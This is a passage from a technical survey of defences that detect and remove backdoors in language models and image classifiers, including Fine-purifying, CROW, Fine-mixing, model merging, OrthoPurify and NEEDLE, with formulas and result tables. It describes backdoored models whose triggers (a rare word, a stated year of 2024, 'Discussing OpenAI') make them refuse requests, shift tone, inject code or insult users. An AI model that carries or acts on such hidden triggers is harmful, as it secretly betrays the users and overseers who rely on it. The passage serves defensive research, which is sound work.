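Divergence ranked neuron A far above neuron B, although A had almost no effect on the attacker's output. A gradient score on triggered text corrects this error but also picks out neurons that the model needs for its ordinary task. A defender who combines the two criteria can look for components that both behave abnormally and influence the attacker's output.

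The table sorts components by how far they depart from clean behaviour and by how strongly the output on triggered text depends on them.

| | Output depends on it weakly | Output depends on it strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Low divergence | An idle part. Removing it changes little. | A working part, such as a neuron that responds to negative words. Removing it damages the model. |
| High divergence | A bystander, such as neuron A. Removing it leaves the backdoor in place. | A likely carrier of the backdoor. |

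Using divergence alone suppresses everything in the bottom row, including parts not involved in the backdoor, while using the gradient alone suppresses everything in the right-hand column, including parts the model needs to function normally.

The simplest way to combine the two criteria is to multiply them. Neuron A has a divergence of 4.5 nats and an estimated influence of 0.002, so its product is about 0.01. Neuron B has 0.125 nats and 1.46, so its product is 0.18. Suppose a neuron C responds to negative words and has an influence of 2, but the trigger shifts it by only 0.01. Its divergence is 0.00005 nats, so its product is 0.0001. Divergence alone would rank A first and the gradient alone would rank C first, but the product ranks B first. X-GRAAD, the defence by Das and colleagues, similarly multiplies attention and gradient, but it scores input words rather than neurons.

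On clean data, a high gradient is instead a reason to keep a component. This is why one of the methods below divides by its gradient score and another adds its own.

### Fine-purifying: drift divided by curvature

Fine-purifying is for a model that someone else has fine-tuned, perhaps on poisoned data, from a public pretrained model. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender has the suspect weights, the clean pretrained weights and a few clean examples of the task. An earlier method that uses the same resources, *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues), resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values and then fine-tunes the model. Fine-purifying instead tries to identify the poisoned weights and reset those.

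Some weights move a long way in ordinary training, so the defender can't judge a weight only by its drift, the distance it moved during fine-tuning. The defender also needs an estimate of how far each weight should have moved. Zhang and colleagues take this estimate from the physical theory of diffusion, which describes how random collisions carry a particle away from its starting point. Training computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, so every step contains some random error, and these errors gradually carry a weight away from its starting value.

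The errors are larger for weights with higher curvature. With learning rate η, batch size B, curvature H and total training time t, the variance that the errors produce is roughly

variance ≈ η × H × t / B

A weight with four times the curvature should therefore drift about twice as far. The relevant H is the curvature on the attacker's data, which the defender doesn't have. If a share λ of that data is poisoned, then

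H = (1 − λ) × H_clean + λ × H_poison

The defender can measure only H_clean, and uses it to compute the indicator

r = δ² / H_clean

where δ is the weight's drift. On average, r is proportional to (1 − λ) + λ × H_poison / H_clean. With 10% poisoned data, a weight that the poisoned examples hardly use has an expected r of 0.9, in units common to all weights. If a weight's curvature is 100 times as high on poisoned examples as on clean ones, its expected r is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9. A high r therefore marks a weight that moved further than clean training explains.

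Instead of applying a cut-off, the method estimates the probability p that a weight is clean and keeps that share of its drift:

new weight = pretrained weight + p × δ

Under the theory, r follows a Gamma distribution, as the square of a Gaussian variable does, with mean k_C for clean weights and a much larger mean k_P for poisoned ones. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that the weight is clean:

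ℓ = ρ / (1 − ρ) × √(k_P / k_C) × exp( −(r / 2) × (1 / k_C − 1 / k_P) )

and p = ℓ / (1 + ℓ). The number ρ is the share of weights that the defender assumes to be clean before looking at r.

Suppose two weights both moved by 0.02, so δ² is 0.0004 for each. The first has a clean curvature of 0.0004, which gives r = 1, and the second has a clean curvature of 0.000025, which gives r = 16. With ρ = 0.5, k_C = 1 and k_P = 100, p is 0.86 for the first weight and 0.004 for the second, so the defender keeps most of the first weight's change and undoes nearly all of the second's.

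The full procedure has five steps:

1. The defender subtracts the pretrained weights from the suspect weights to get each δ.
2. The defender estimates each weight's curvature from squared gradients on clean data, averaged over several points on the straight line between the two sets of weights.
3. The defender computes r for every weight. To estimate k_C and k_P, the defender provisionally treats the share ρ with the lowest r as clean and the rest as poisoned, and averages r in each group.
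4. The defender computes p and moves each weight back towards its pretrained value.
5. The defender fine-tunes the result for 100 steps on eight clean examples per class.

The diffusion argument assumes that random error outweighs a weight's systematic movement, but a model learns a task only because some weights move consistently in one direction. A weight that learned something useful may therefore also have a high r. The defender's clean dataset is also small, so it may not contain every word that matters. If a word is missing, its embedding has a clean gradient of zero and any drift in it looks extreme, whether the word is a trigger or a legitimate word that occurred only in the fine-tuning data.

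Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, using four datasets covering news topics, film reviews and two tasks that compare pairs of texts. The trigger was either a rare word or the sentence "I watch this movie." The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across the four datasets.

| Model and trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Fine-mixing | Fine-purifying |
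|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 98.7% | 98.6% | 90.5% | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| BERT, sentence | 98.6% | 98.7% | 74.2% | 52.1% | 25.8% |
| RoBERTa, word | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.2% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 99.0% | 98.9% | 62.5% | 36.0% | 19.2% |

Fine-purifying left a lower ASR than Fine-mixing in 13 of the 16 individual tests. Its advantage was largest for sentence triggers and close to zero for trigger words in RoBERTa. The ASR it left ranged from 3.3% for a word trigger in BERT on news topics to 61.0% for a word trigger in BERT on question pairs. Clean accuracy fell by five to six points on average, partly because Zhang and colleagues allowed each method a loss up to a fixed limit when choosing ρ, to make the comparison fair.

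ONION, an input filter that looks for out-of-place words, did better against trigger words, with an ASR of about 13%. It left ASR above 82% against the trigger sentence, because few words in that sentence look out of place. Fine-purifying also reduced average ASR to 13.6% for LWP, the attack that poisons every layer, and to 21.2% for sentence-structure triggers.

The pretrained weights can come from a different release than the one the attacker started from. Zhang and colleagues replaced the original weights with public versions that other developers had adapted to financial or legal text. With these substitutes, average ASR fell from 28.8% to 26.5% for BERT but rose from 18.4% to 27.0% for RoBERTa. They argue that substitutes can work because public versions of a model differ mainly in directions unrelated to the task or the backdoor.

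The reference must, however, be free of the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the pretrained model itself, both sets of weights contain the backdoor, so it cancels out of their difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Fine-purifying therefore can't remove a transferable backdoor that came with the pretrained weights, unless the defender can find another release that the attacker didn't tamper with.

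### Adding attention similarity to gradient sensitivity

The attention-head defence of Jin and colleagues comes closest to explicitly combining the two criteria. It scores each head by its similarity to other heads and by how strongly the loss depends on it, and it needs no clean model.

Attention heads usually attend to different things on clean text, so high similarity between heads is a divergence from clean behaviour. Jin and colleagues measured this similarity in backdoored Llama-2 models. For each head, they recorded the attention that generated tokens gave to the prompt, flattened it into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The table gives the 99th percentile, the level that one pair of heads in a hundred exceeded.

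| Trigger | Clean text | Triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Sentence structure (HiddenKiller) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Several triggers together (CBA) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

They suggest that because the trigger is the simplest cue to the answer, many attention heads attend to it at once and give little weight to the rest of the text.

Similarity alone would flag many healthy heads. Each head in Llama-2-7B shares its layer with 31 others. If similarities were independent, about a quarter of the heads would have at least one match above the 99th percentile even on clean text. Jin and colleagues add the gradient to avoid flagging heads that are similar but harmless. Their safety score is

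S = 1 − [ α × similarity + (1 − α) × G / G_max ]

Here similarity is the head's highest cosine similarity with any other head. G is the average size of the product of the head's output and the loss gradient with respect to that output, as in the first-order score, and G_max is the largest G of any head. A head is suspicious if S is below a threshold τ, safe if S is above 1 − τ, and intermediate otherwise.

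The choice of α determines which healthy heads the defender flags by mistake. The table shows how three invented heads score against a threshold of 0.3, once with equal weights and once with α = 0.7, the value Jin and colleagues used.

| Head | Similarity | G / G_max | S, α = 0.5 | S, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Q | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.480 | 0.292 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.275 | 0.365 |

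Because the two criteria are added together, a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. With equal weights, the defender flags P and R, although R has no close match and may just be important to the task. With α at 0.7, the defender doesn't flag R but does flag Q, which hardly affects the loss. Similarity counts for more at the published settings. A head with a similarity of 1 is flagged at any gradient above zero, while the head with the largest gradient is flagged only if its similarity is above 0.57.

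The defence works as follows:

1. The defender monitors the model's inputs and measures how similar the heads become on each one. Unusually high similarity suggests a trigger.
2. The defender uses that input to score the heads and sort them into the three groups.
3. The defender averages the attention patterns of the safe heads and trains the suspicious heads to match this average, by minimising the squared difference. The safe heads stay fixed.
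4. The defender fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for safe heads and 0.000005 for suspicious ones, so that the suspicious heads hardly change again.
5. The defender checks the model's performance and, if necessary, sorts the heads again and repeats the process.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but in this form the method can't start until an attacker uses the trigger. Jin and colleagues call the procedure label-free, although computing G requires a label for the loss. With a single input and two possible labels, the choice of label makes no difference, because dividing by G_max cancels its effect. With more labels, the choice can change the ranking, and they don't explain which label to use.

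The alignment in step 3 moves every suspicious head towards the same average pattern, so the repaired heads become more alike. If the defender sorts the heads again in step 5, the best-aligned ones will have a similarity close to 1 and may look suspicious for that reason alone.

For the classification tests, Jin and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, a much larger share than in most of the studies above. Besides BadNets and HiddenKiller, they used Cbat (which uses exclamatory sentences as triggers), NWS (which substitutes synonyms) and BGMAttack (which has ChatGPT rewrite the text). The table gives ASR before and after the defence.

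| Attack | BERT, sentiment | BERT, news topics | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.67% → 11.23% | 99.12% → 9.87% | 88.73% → 25.61% | 82.34% → 28.14% |
| HiddenKiller | 94.16% → 15.66% | 95.01% → 11.35% | 83.27% → 20.16% | 81.28% → 30.45% |
| Cbat | 95.42% → 20.36% | 94.23% → 20.84% | 85.31% → 23.14% | 78.37% → 23.49% |
| NWS | 90.23% → 15.48% | 92.78% → 14.33% | 89.25% → 18.33% | 75.69% → 22.97% |
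| BGMAttack | 91.27% → 21.73% | 97.15% → 19.37% | 84.19% → 23.07% | 80.15% → 24.38% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points, and in several cases it rose slightly. Unlike PURE, the method handled sentence-level triggers about as well as rare-word triggers. On Llama-2-7B, however, about a fifth to a third of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's label. Maximum-entropy fine-tuning, which doesn't score components, left a lower ASR in five of the 20 tests.

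Jin and colleagues also tested backdoors in text generation. In sentiment steering, the trigger changes the tone of the answer, and in targeted refusal, it makes the model decline the request. The triggers were the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" (VPI), a statement that the year is 2024 (Sleeper Agent), and a combination of several triggers (CBA).

| Model and behaviour | VPI | Sleeper Agent | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
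| Llama-2-7B, steering | 86.31% → 24.57% | 93.13% → 16.99% | 90.47% → 23.18% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 97.36% → 14.45% | 96.64% → 11.37% | 89.36% → 15.40% |
| Mistral-7B, steering | 87.34% → 20.32% | 95.77% → 25.71% | 90.89% → 18.13% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 98.45% → 15.14% | 99.01% → 8.54% | 96.40% → 11.30% |

The defence left a lower ASR than all three rival methods in every refusal test. But GraCeFul, a gradient-based method, did better in five of the six steering tests, with an ASR as low as 9.03%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone spreads over the whole answer and so doesn't make the heads converge as clearly as a refusal does.

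### Weight changes first, gradient norms second

A defender can also use the criteria one after the other. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this for image classifiers with a method called TSBD. They choose what to remove by how far weights change, then limit the size of the gradients during repair fine-tuning.

To find suspect neurons, the defender copies the model and uses gradient ascent to raise the copy's loss on clean images until it gets only about 10% of them right. The defender then scores each neuron by summing the absolute changes in its weights. If a neuron's weights go from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.3, 0.1), its score is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5.

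Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that changed most in this process also tended to change most when the researchers trained the model to forget triggered images, a test that requires the trigger. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) offers an explanation. Gradient ascent favours any change that increases the model's errors, and amplifying a neuron that pushes images towards the attacker's label does this effectively.

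The score compares the model with a damaged copy of itself, so it needs no clean reference. It is also close to a gradient score, because one step of plain gradient ascent changes each weight by exactly the learning rate times its gradient. Unlike Fine-purifying, the method therefore doesn't combine two independent signals.

The defender then returns to the original model and selects the 15% of neurons with the highest scores. Within this group, the defender sets the 70% of weights that changed most to zero. In four tests, this reduced ASR to 0% but left clean accuracy between 80.9% and 83.1%, so the model needed repair. The loss for repair fine-tuning is

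loss = task loss + λ × ‖∇ task loss‖₂

The added term penalises large gradients because neurons in the backdoored models had larger gradients than those in clean ones. Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so Lin and colleagues approximate it with a weighted average of two ordinary gradients, one at the current weights and one after a small step that increases the loss.

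With 10% of the training data poisoned, TSBD reduced average ASR over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.3% to 2.2%, and average clean accuracy rose slightly to 91.7%. In the same comparison, ASR was 36.5% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 29.3% after the unlearn-and-recover method of *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. On Tiny-ImageNet, TSBD reduced average ASR from 99.2% to 1.0% and lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points. TSBD worked less well with 1% poisoned data, possibly because backdoor neurons then change less during unlearning.

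Lin and colleagues tested convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but no language model. The most similar procedure tested on language models is DeCNIP, which uses gradients to search for a surrogate trigger and then selects neurons by divergence. Its results don't show that measuring weight changes during unlearning would locate a backdoor in a text generator, or that penalizing gradients would stop one from returning.

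### One objective without suspect components

The three methods above decide which parts of the model to change. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) distinguishes such methods from those that neutralise a backdoor through special fine-tuning without identifying any neurons. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with text generators, combining divergence and gradient in a single training objective.

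CROW relies on how a token's representation changes from layer to layer. In a clean Llama-2-7B, the representations after consecutive layers point in similar directions, whether or not the text contains the trigger. In a backdoored version, the trigger caused abrupt changes of direction in the early and middle layers. Min and colleagues measure these changes with a consistency loss:

L_cons = average of (1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}))

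where h_l is a token's representation after layer l and the average runs over tokens and layers. If three pairs of layers have cosines of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60, the loss is (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.15.

Clean text alone wouldn't cause the abrupt changes, so CROW uses gradients to create inputs that do:

1. The defender runs clean text through the model and computes the consistency loss.
2. The defender computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every number in the input embeddings, and shifts each number by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.
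3. The defender runs the shifted embeddings through the model and computes the consistency loss again.
4. The defender updates the model to reduce the ordinary language loss on the clean text plus α times the consistency loss on the shifted embeddings.

The training reduces divergence on inputs whose embeddings have been shifted using the gradient. These shifted embeddings stand in for the unknown trigger, although they needn't correspond to any real words.

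Min and colleagues argue that consistent layers prevent a small disturbance from growing. A disturbance that grows by 10% at each of 32 layers ends up about 21 times as large, while one that grows by 1% per layer ends up only about 1.4 times as large. The argument is only suggestive, because a small change of direction on the training texts doesn't limit how much a layer amplifies disturbances on other texts. Consistency also can't be the only goal, because its loss is zero when no layer changes the direction of any representation, and such a model would do almost no useful processing. The language loss counteracts this, and α sets the balance between the two losses.

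The tests used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes per model. On Llama-2-7B, CROW reduced the average ASR of five sentiment-steering attacks from 33% to 0.5%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 10%. ASR fell from 65.0% to 0.5% for BadNets and from 63.3% to 2.1% for CTBA, which combines several triggers. After CROW, a code-injection backdoor had an ASR of 0.9% in CodeLlama-7B and 3.0% in CodeLlama-13B.

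Refusal was harder to remove. On Llama-2-7B, the BadNets refusal backdoor still worked on 19.6% of triggered requests, down from 94.5%. Raising α by 1 reduced this to below 3%, but a defender without the trigger wouldn't know that α was too low. The effect on normal ability varied. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers from 0 to 10, one Llama-2-7B model improved from 2.72 to 3.80, while Mistral-7B fell from 5.18 to 4.54.

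### Leaving out one criterion

Showing that both criteria contribute to a low ASR requires an ablation, a test that repeats the experiment with one part missing. For Fine-purifying, Zhang and colleagues replaced the indicator r with drift alone, curvature alone, or no information about the weights. The ASR and accuracy figures are averages over both models, both triggers and all four datasets.

| What determines the reset | ASR | Clean accuracy | Average rank of altered weights | Altered weights in top 1% |
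|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and curvature | 23.60% | 86.19% | 0.06% | 98.7% |
| Drift only | 38.10% | 85.79% | 0.98% | 95.4% |
| Curvature only | 63.28% | 89.71% | 8.88% | 0.0% |
| Random choice | 36.48% | 85.55% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| Equal share of every drift | 35.89% | 85.50% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

Combining drift and curvature left an attack success rate about 12 points lower than the methods that ignore the weights' scores, with slightly higher accuracy. Drift alone was no better than choosing weights at random. Curvature alone was far worse, but it also preserved more accuracy, so the comparison isn't quite even. These results are good evidence that combining the two criteria helps, at least in small classifiers with a clean reference.

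The last two columns come from a separate test in which the attacker altered only the trigger word's embedding, so the altered weights were known. A rank of 0.06% means that these weights were, on average, very near the top of the list. Drift alone also found most of them, but it was no better than random choice at backdoor removal. A backdoor confined to one rare word is evidently much easier to locate than one spread through the model.

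For TSBD, Lin and colleagues compared repair fine-tuning with and without the gradient penalty. Both versions started from the same model, with the suspect weights already set to zero.

| Attack | ASR without penalty | ASR with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 6.39% | 2.61% |
| LF | 5.57% | 2.64% |
| SSBA | 7.60% | 1.66% |

The penalty helped in every case, but most of the improvement came from choosing and zeroing weights. Lin and colleagues also compared their ranking of neurons with how much each neuron's activation actually changes when the trigger appears. The ranking matched these changes better than four rival scores did, which supports the choice of neurons. Neither test shows the effect of the gradient penalty without the zeroing.

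Min and colleagues varied CROW's ε from 0.1 to 1.0 on CodeLlama-7B and found that values up to 0.3 reduced ASR without harming the model's answers. The experiment didn't include ε = 0, so it doesn't show how well consistency training would work on unshifted text. It also didn't compare gradient-guided shifts with random ones.

We know of no test that uses only one term of Jin and colleagues' safety score. Their ablation keeps the score and removes a repair step, either alignment or fine-tuning. On BERT with BadNets, alignment without fine-tuning left ASR at 18.36% and clean accuracy at 83.39%, while fine-tuning without alignment left them at 53.37% and 92.39%. Alignment therefore accounts for most of the backdoor removal, and fine-tuning restores accuracy. They also varied α and found the lowest ASR between 0.6 and 0.8, which suggests that similarity matters more than the gradient but doesn't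 show how much the gradient adds.

Chapagain and colleagues tested the criteria separately on BERT. Gradient-based pruning worked best against sentence-structure triggers, while reinforcement-learning and Bayesian pruning worked better against style triggers. They didn't test a score that combined gradient and variance.

Jin and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. ASR fell steadily as they raised τ, which marks more heads as suspicious, so some of the benefit may come from how many heads are realigned rather than which ones. This is plausible because, in Fine-mixing, returning randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values removed more than half of the backdoor's effect.

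## Suppressing the suspect components and repairing the model

To remove the backdoor after ranking a model's components, the defender has to decide how to change the highest-ranked ones and how many to change.

### Four operations on the weights

The simplest operation is to multiply a component's weights by zero, or by a small number such as the 0.1 that DeCNIP uses. The defender can also reset weights to earlier trusted values, replace whole weight matrices with those of another model, or remove one direction from a matrix. In the table, w is a single weight, W is a weight matrix and b is a unit vector.

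| Operation | New weights | What it requires | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing or shrinking | c × w, where c is 0 or small | A ranking of components | Any normal ability that uses the same component |
| Resetting | m × w + (1 − m) × w_pre, where m is 0 or 1 | Clean pretrained weights | What the model learned in fine-tuning |
| Replacing modules | W_proxy in place of W | A model of the same design, trained for a similar task | A poor fit between matrices from different models |
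| Projecting out a direction | W − b(bᵀW) | A direction, estimated from triggered text or a clean reference | Anything else the model represents in that direction |

Resetting a component to its pretrained weights usually disrupts the model less than zeroing it, because the pretrained weights are still roughly compatible with the surrounding layers, while zeroing removes the component's contribution altogether.

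Projection subtracts from each matrix column w the part that lies along the backdoor's direction b. The product bᵀw measures the size of that part. With b = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 2), the product is 2.2 and the column becomes (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to b. If b were (0, 1), the operation would set the column's second number to zero. Projection can therefore remove a backdoor that changes thousands of numbers slightly, as long as those changes lie along b.

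### How much to suppress

As the defender suppresses more of the model, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both tend to fall. A good stopping point is after ASR has collapsed but before accuracy has. As with Fine-Pruning, a defender without triggered text can measure only clean accuracy, so the usual rule is to set a minimum accuracy and suppress as much as possible without falling below it.

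Zhang and colleagues used this rule when they applied Fine-mixing, their random reset, to fine-tuned BERT models. They set the minimum at 89% for SST-2, 91% for IMDb and 93% for Amazon product reviews, two to three points below what BERT reaches with the full training data. For two tasks that compare pairs of texts, they had to lower it to 80%.

Their results show that the accuracy curve is not enough to tell whether a backdoor has been removed. On IMDb, two models with a trigger word ended up with almost the same clean accuracy, 91.3% and 91.9%. ASR was 9.1% in the less accurate model and 66.2% in the more accurate one, so a defender looking only at accuracy would have preferred the model with the higher ASR. The attacker had trained that model from scratch rather than from a clean classifier.

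The usable range can also be narrow. For a trigger word on SST-2, Fine-mixing worked when the defender kept between 5% and 30% of the suspect weights, and worked best near 20%. A variant that kept the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning worked only between 1% and 5%. In one hard case, ASR stayed above 70% whatever share of the weights the defender kept. The defender had 64 clean examples, the trigger was a sentence, and the task was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question.

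A defender can try to estimate the hidden curve from inputs that are probably triggered, as in Guided Module Substitution, or look for a natural gap in the scores that doesn't depend on accuracy, as in OrthoPurify.

### Borrowing weights from other models

After the random reset, Fine-mixing fine-tunes the model on 64 clean sentences. It ranks only the word embeddings, because 64 sentences are unlikely to contain a rare trigger word. For each word, the defender computes

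‖δ‖₂ / log(max(f, 20))

where δ is the change in the word's embedding since pretraining and f is the word's frequency in ordinary text. Fine-tuning normally moves common words further than rare ones, so a rare word that has moved a long way is suspicious. On SST-2 the trigger scored 0.44 and all other words scored below 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring embeddings.

The method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 16.6% on SST-2, 17.9% on IMDb and 12.0% on Amazon reviews, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, under the same accuracy limits, left ASR at or near 100%. Keeping the weights that had changed most, instead of a random selection, gave worse results on all three datasets. This makes sense if those weights include the ones that carry the backdoor.

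A defender with clean pretrained weights could also discard the suspect model and train a new one, which would have no backdoor. On SST-2, 64 sentences are too few for this. A new BERT reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 89.5% after Fine-mixing. Fine-mixing's advantage was much smaller on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. With 512 clean examples, a new model reached 77.2% and Fine-mixing reached 80.3%. Those three extra points would rarely justify the remaining risk, since one trigger sentence still had an ASR of 37.8% after Fine-mixing.

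Merging goes further and needs neither pretrained weights nor clean data. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, average the suspect model with others trained for the same task:

W′ = (W_suspect + W₁ + … + W_{n−1}) / n

Averaging six models reduces each attacker's changes to a sixth of their original size. The other models may also be poisoned, provided their triggers differ. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for BERT on SST-2. "Five poisoned models" is the average of five models, one poisoned by each attack, so every trigger in the table was planted in one of them.

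| Attack | No defence | Averaged with one clean model | Five poisoned models | Five poisoned and one clean | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms (LWS) | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label (BITE) | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

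Averaging five poisoned models worked far better than averaging one poisoned model with a clean one, so diluting each backdoor matters more than including a clean model. Clean accuracy was 92.9%, slightly higher than before merging. Results were less even on other tasks. With six merged models, average ASR was within one point of a clean model's on news topics, but 11 points above it on QNLI.

Guided Module Substitution needs only one other model, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, call the proxy. It works with six kinds of weight matrix, four in each attention layer and two in each MLP block, and searches for a combination of kinds and layers to replace:

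1. The defender draws a sample of the possibly poisoned training data to measure accuracy. The defender also collects the examples on which the suspect model is most confident, because poisoned examples tend to be among them.
2. The defender starts with all the matrices replaced by the proxy's.
3. The defender tries giving back each kind of matrix, or each layer, to the suspect model. A score weighs the estimated reduction in ASR against the loss of accuracy, and the defender makes the change with the best score.
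4. The defender repeats step 3 until the score stops improving, and keeps the best combination found.

A 12-layer model has 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations of kinds and layers, so the stepwise search saves a lot of work. The estimates in step 1 can be poor as long as they rank the combinations correctly. The defender needs some of the original training data, which a user who downloaded only the model won't have, although Tong and colleagues suggest that 1% may be enough.

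On SST-2, with a proxy trained on IMDb, the method reduced ASR from at least 96.5% to between 1.9% and 10.4% for four attacks. Simple averaging with the same proxy left ASR between 56.2% and 84.4%. But the proxy alone already had an ASR of only 4.3% to 13.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.1%. After substitution, accuracy was about 92%, compared with 96% for the suspect model, so the search recovered less than half of the accuracy the user would have lost by switching to the proxy.

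The next table compares these methods with PURE, which prunes attention heads. All figures are for SST-2, and those in brackets are for an unpoisoned model in the same study, where available.

| Method | Needs besides the suspect model | ASR, rare words | ASR, sentence structure | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Clean task data | 14.6% (8.3%) | 34.5% (25.5%) | 90.5–91.6% |
| Fine-mixing | Clean pretrained weights, 64 sentences | 14.2% | 22.1% | 89.2–89.5% |
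| Merging six models | Five other models for the same task | 12.7% (8.6%) | 19.2% (16.8%) | 92.9% |
| Guided Module Substitution | One proxy, some training data | 4.5% (4.1%) | 10.4% (16.5%) | 91.2–91.6% |

Fine-mixing and merging, which use weights from other models, did at least as well as careful pruning against rare-word triggers and better against sentence-structure triggers, even though they involve almost no attempt to locate the backdoor. Their drawback is that suitable models may not be available. Tong and colleagues counted 262 BERT models trained on SST-2 on one public hub, but few tasks are as popular, and a company's private task may have no other model.

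Tong and colleagues also tested PURE on SST-2. ASR was 0.0% for all four attacks, but clean accuracy was only 50.9%. Of the 872 reviews in the test set, 444 (50.9%) are positive. The pruned model had evidently labelled every review positive, so no trigger could make it label a positive review negative.

### OrthoPurify: removing directions from the weight update

The methods above replace many healthy weights along with the poisoned ones. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* proposes OrthoPurify, which tries to remove only the part of the fine-tuning that ordinary training wouldn't have produced. The method needs the clean pretrained weights and a few clean examples.

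For each weight matrix, the defender takes these steps:

1. The defender subtracts the pretrained weights from the suspect weights. The result is the suspect update, ΔW.
2. The defender fine-tunes the pretrained model for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and subtracts the pretrained weights again. This gives a "pseudo-benign" update.
3. The defender applies singular value decomposition to both updates and keeps the ten strongest directions of each. Each set of ten spans a subspace. If the columns of V_s and V_p are these directions for the suspect and pseudo-benign updates, a further decomposition, V_sᵀV_p = P × diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) × Qᵀ, gives ten principal angles between the subspaces.
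4. The defender treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked. The corresponding columns of V_sP form a matrix D.
5. The defender removes these directions from the update: W′ = W − ΔW × D × Dᵀ.

An angle near 0° means that both updates contain the direction, and one near 90° means that only the suspect update does. For example, cosines of 0.95 and 0.20 correspond to angles of 18° and 78°. The defender keeps the direction at 18°, which clean training also produces, and removes the one at 78°.

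The method needs only the directions in which training moves the weights, so eight steps of training are enough, though far too few to produce a good model. The hijacked directions identified after just two steps already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those from a fully trained clean model.

The 50° threshold comes from a gap in the angles. In comparisons of backdoored models with a fully trained clean one, most angles were below 30° and one was above 70° for all six attacks. Any threshold from 30° to 70° gave an ASR of 0% in a test with four attacks. The number of directions compared mattered more. With three instead of ten, several backdoors kept a high ASR because the hijacked direction wasn't among them.

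The tests of OrthoPurify used two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, with a trigger in the image meant to make the model output a fixed phrase. Across both models, two tasks and six attacks, the method reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 cases. Performance on clean images stayed the same or improved in most cases. The worst loss was on LLaVA, where the method lowered the question-answering score from 70.2 to 61.4 for one of the attacks. It caused no loss on clean models in the examples reported, so a user could apply it without knowing whether a model has a backdoor.

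In most of these tests, the attacker changed only the adapter, a small module that connects the image encoder to the language model. OrthoPurify also reached 0% when the attacker fine-tuned all seven billion parameters of LLaVA, including its language model. This is encouraging for text-only models, but nobody has reported a test with a trigger in the text. As with Fine-purifying, a backdoor in the pretrained weights would cancel out in step 1.

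*Plato's Form* (2026) presents a related method for language models that uses directions prepared in advance. It derives these backdoor "prototypes" from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers where a suspect model's update resembles them, and suppresses the matching part with adjustable strength. Applying the method to clean models hardly changed their accuracy on SST-2 and an emotion dataset, because little of their updates matched the prototypes. The method can help only if the attacker's backdoor resembles those used to derive the prototypes.

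### NEEDLE: removing a direction from the activations

Sometimes the defender has neither pretrained weights nor similar models but knows the trigger, perhaps because a scanner such as Microsoft's has recovered it. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method designed for this situation that uses a formula to edit a text generator's weights without any training.

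The defender runs the model on 100 prompts, with and without the trigger, and averages its internal activations over the tokens of each answer. For each layer, the backdoor direction b is the difference between the averages with and without the trigger, minus the part parallel to the average without it. For the backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the trigger moved activations in one layer about 39 standard deviations in this direction.

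Projecting out b alone makes the model less safe, because b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, from 100 pairs of refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts. It then removes the backdoor using only the part of b that lies outside them:

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

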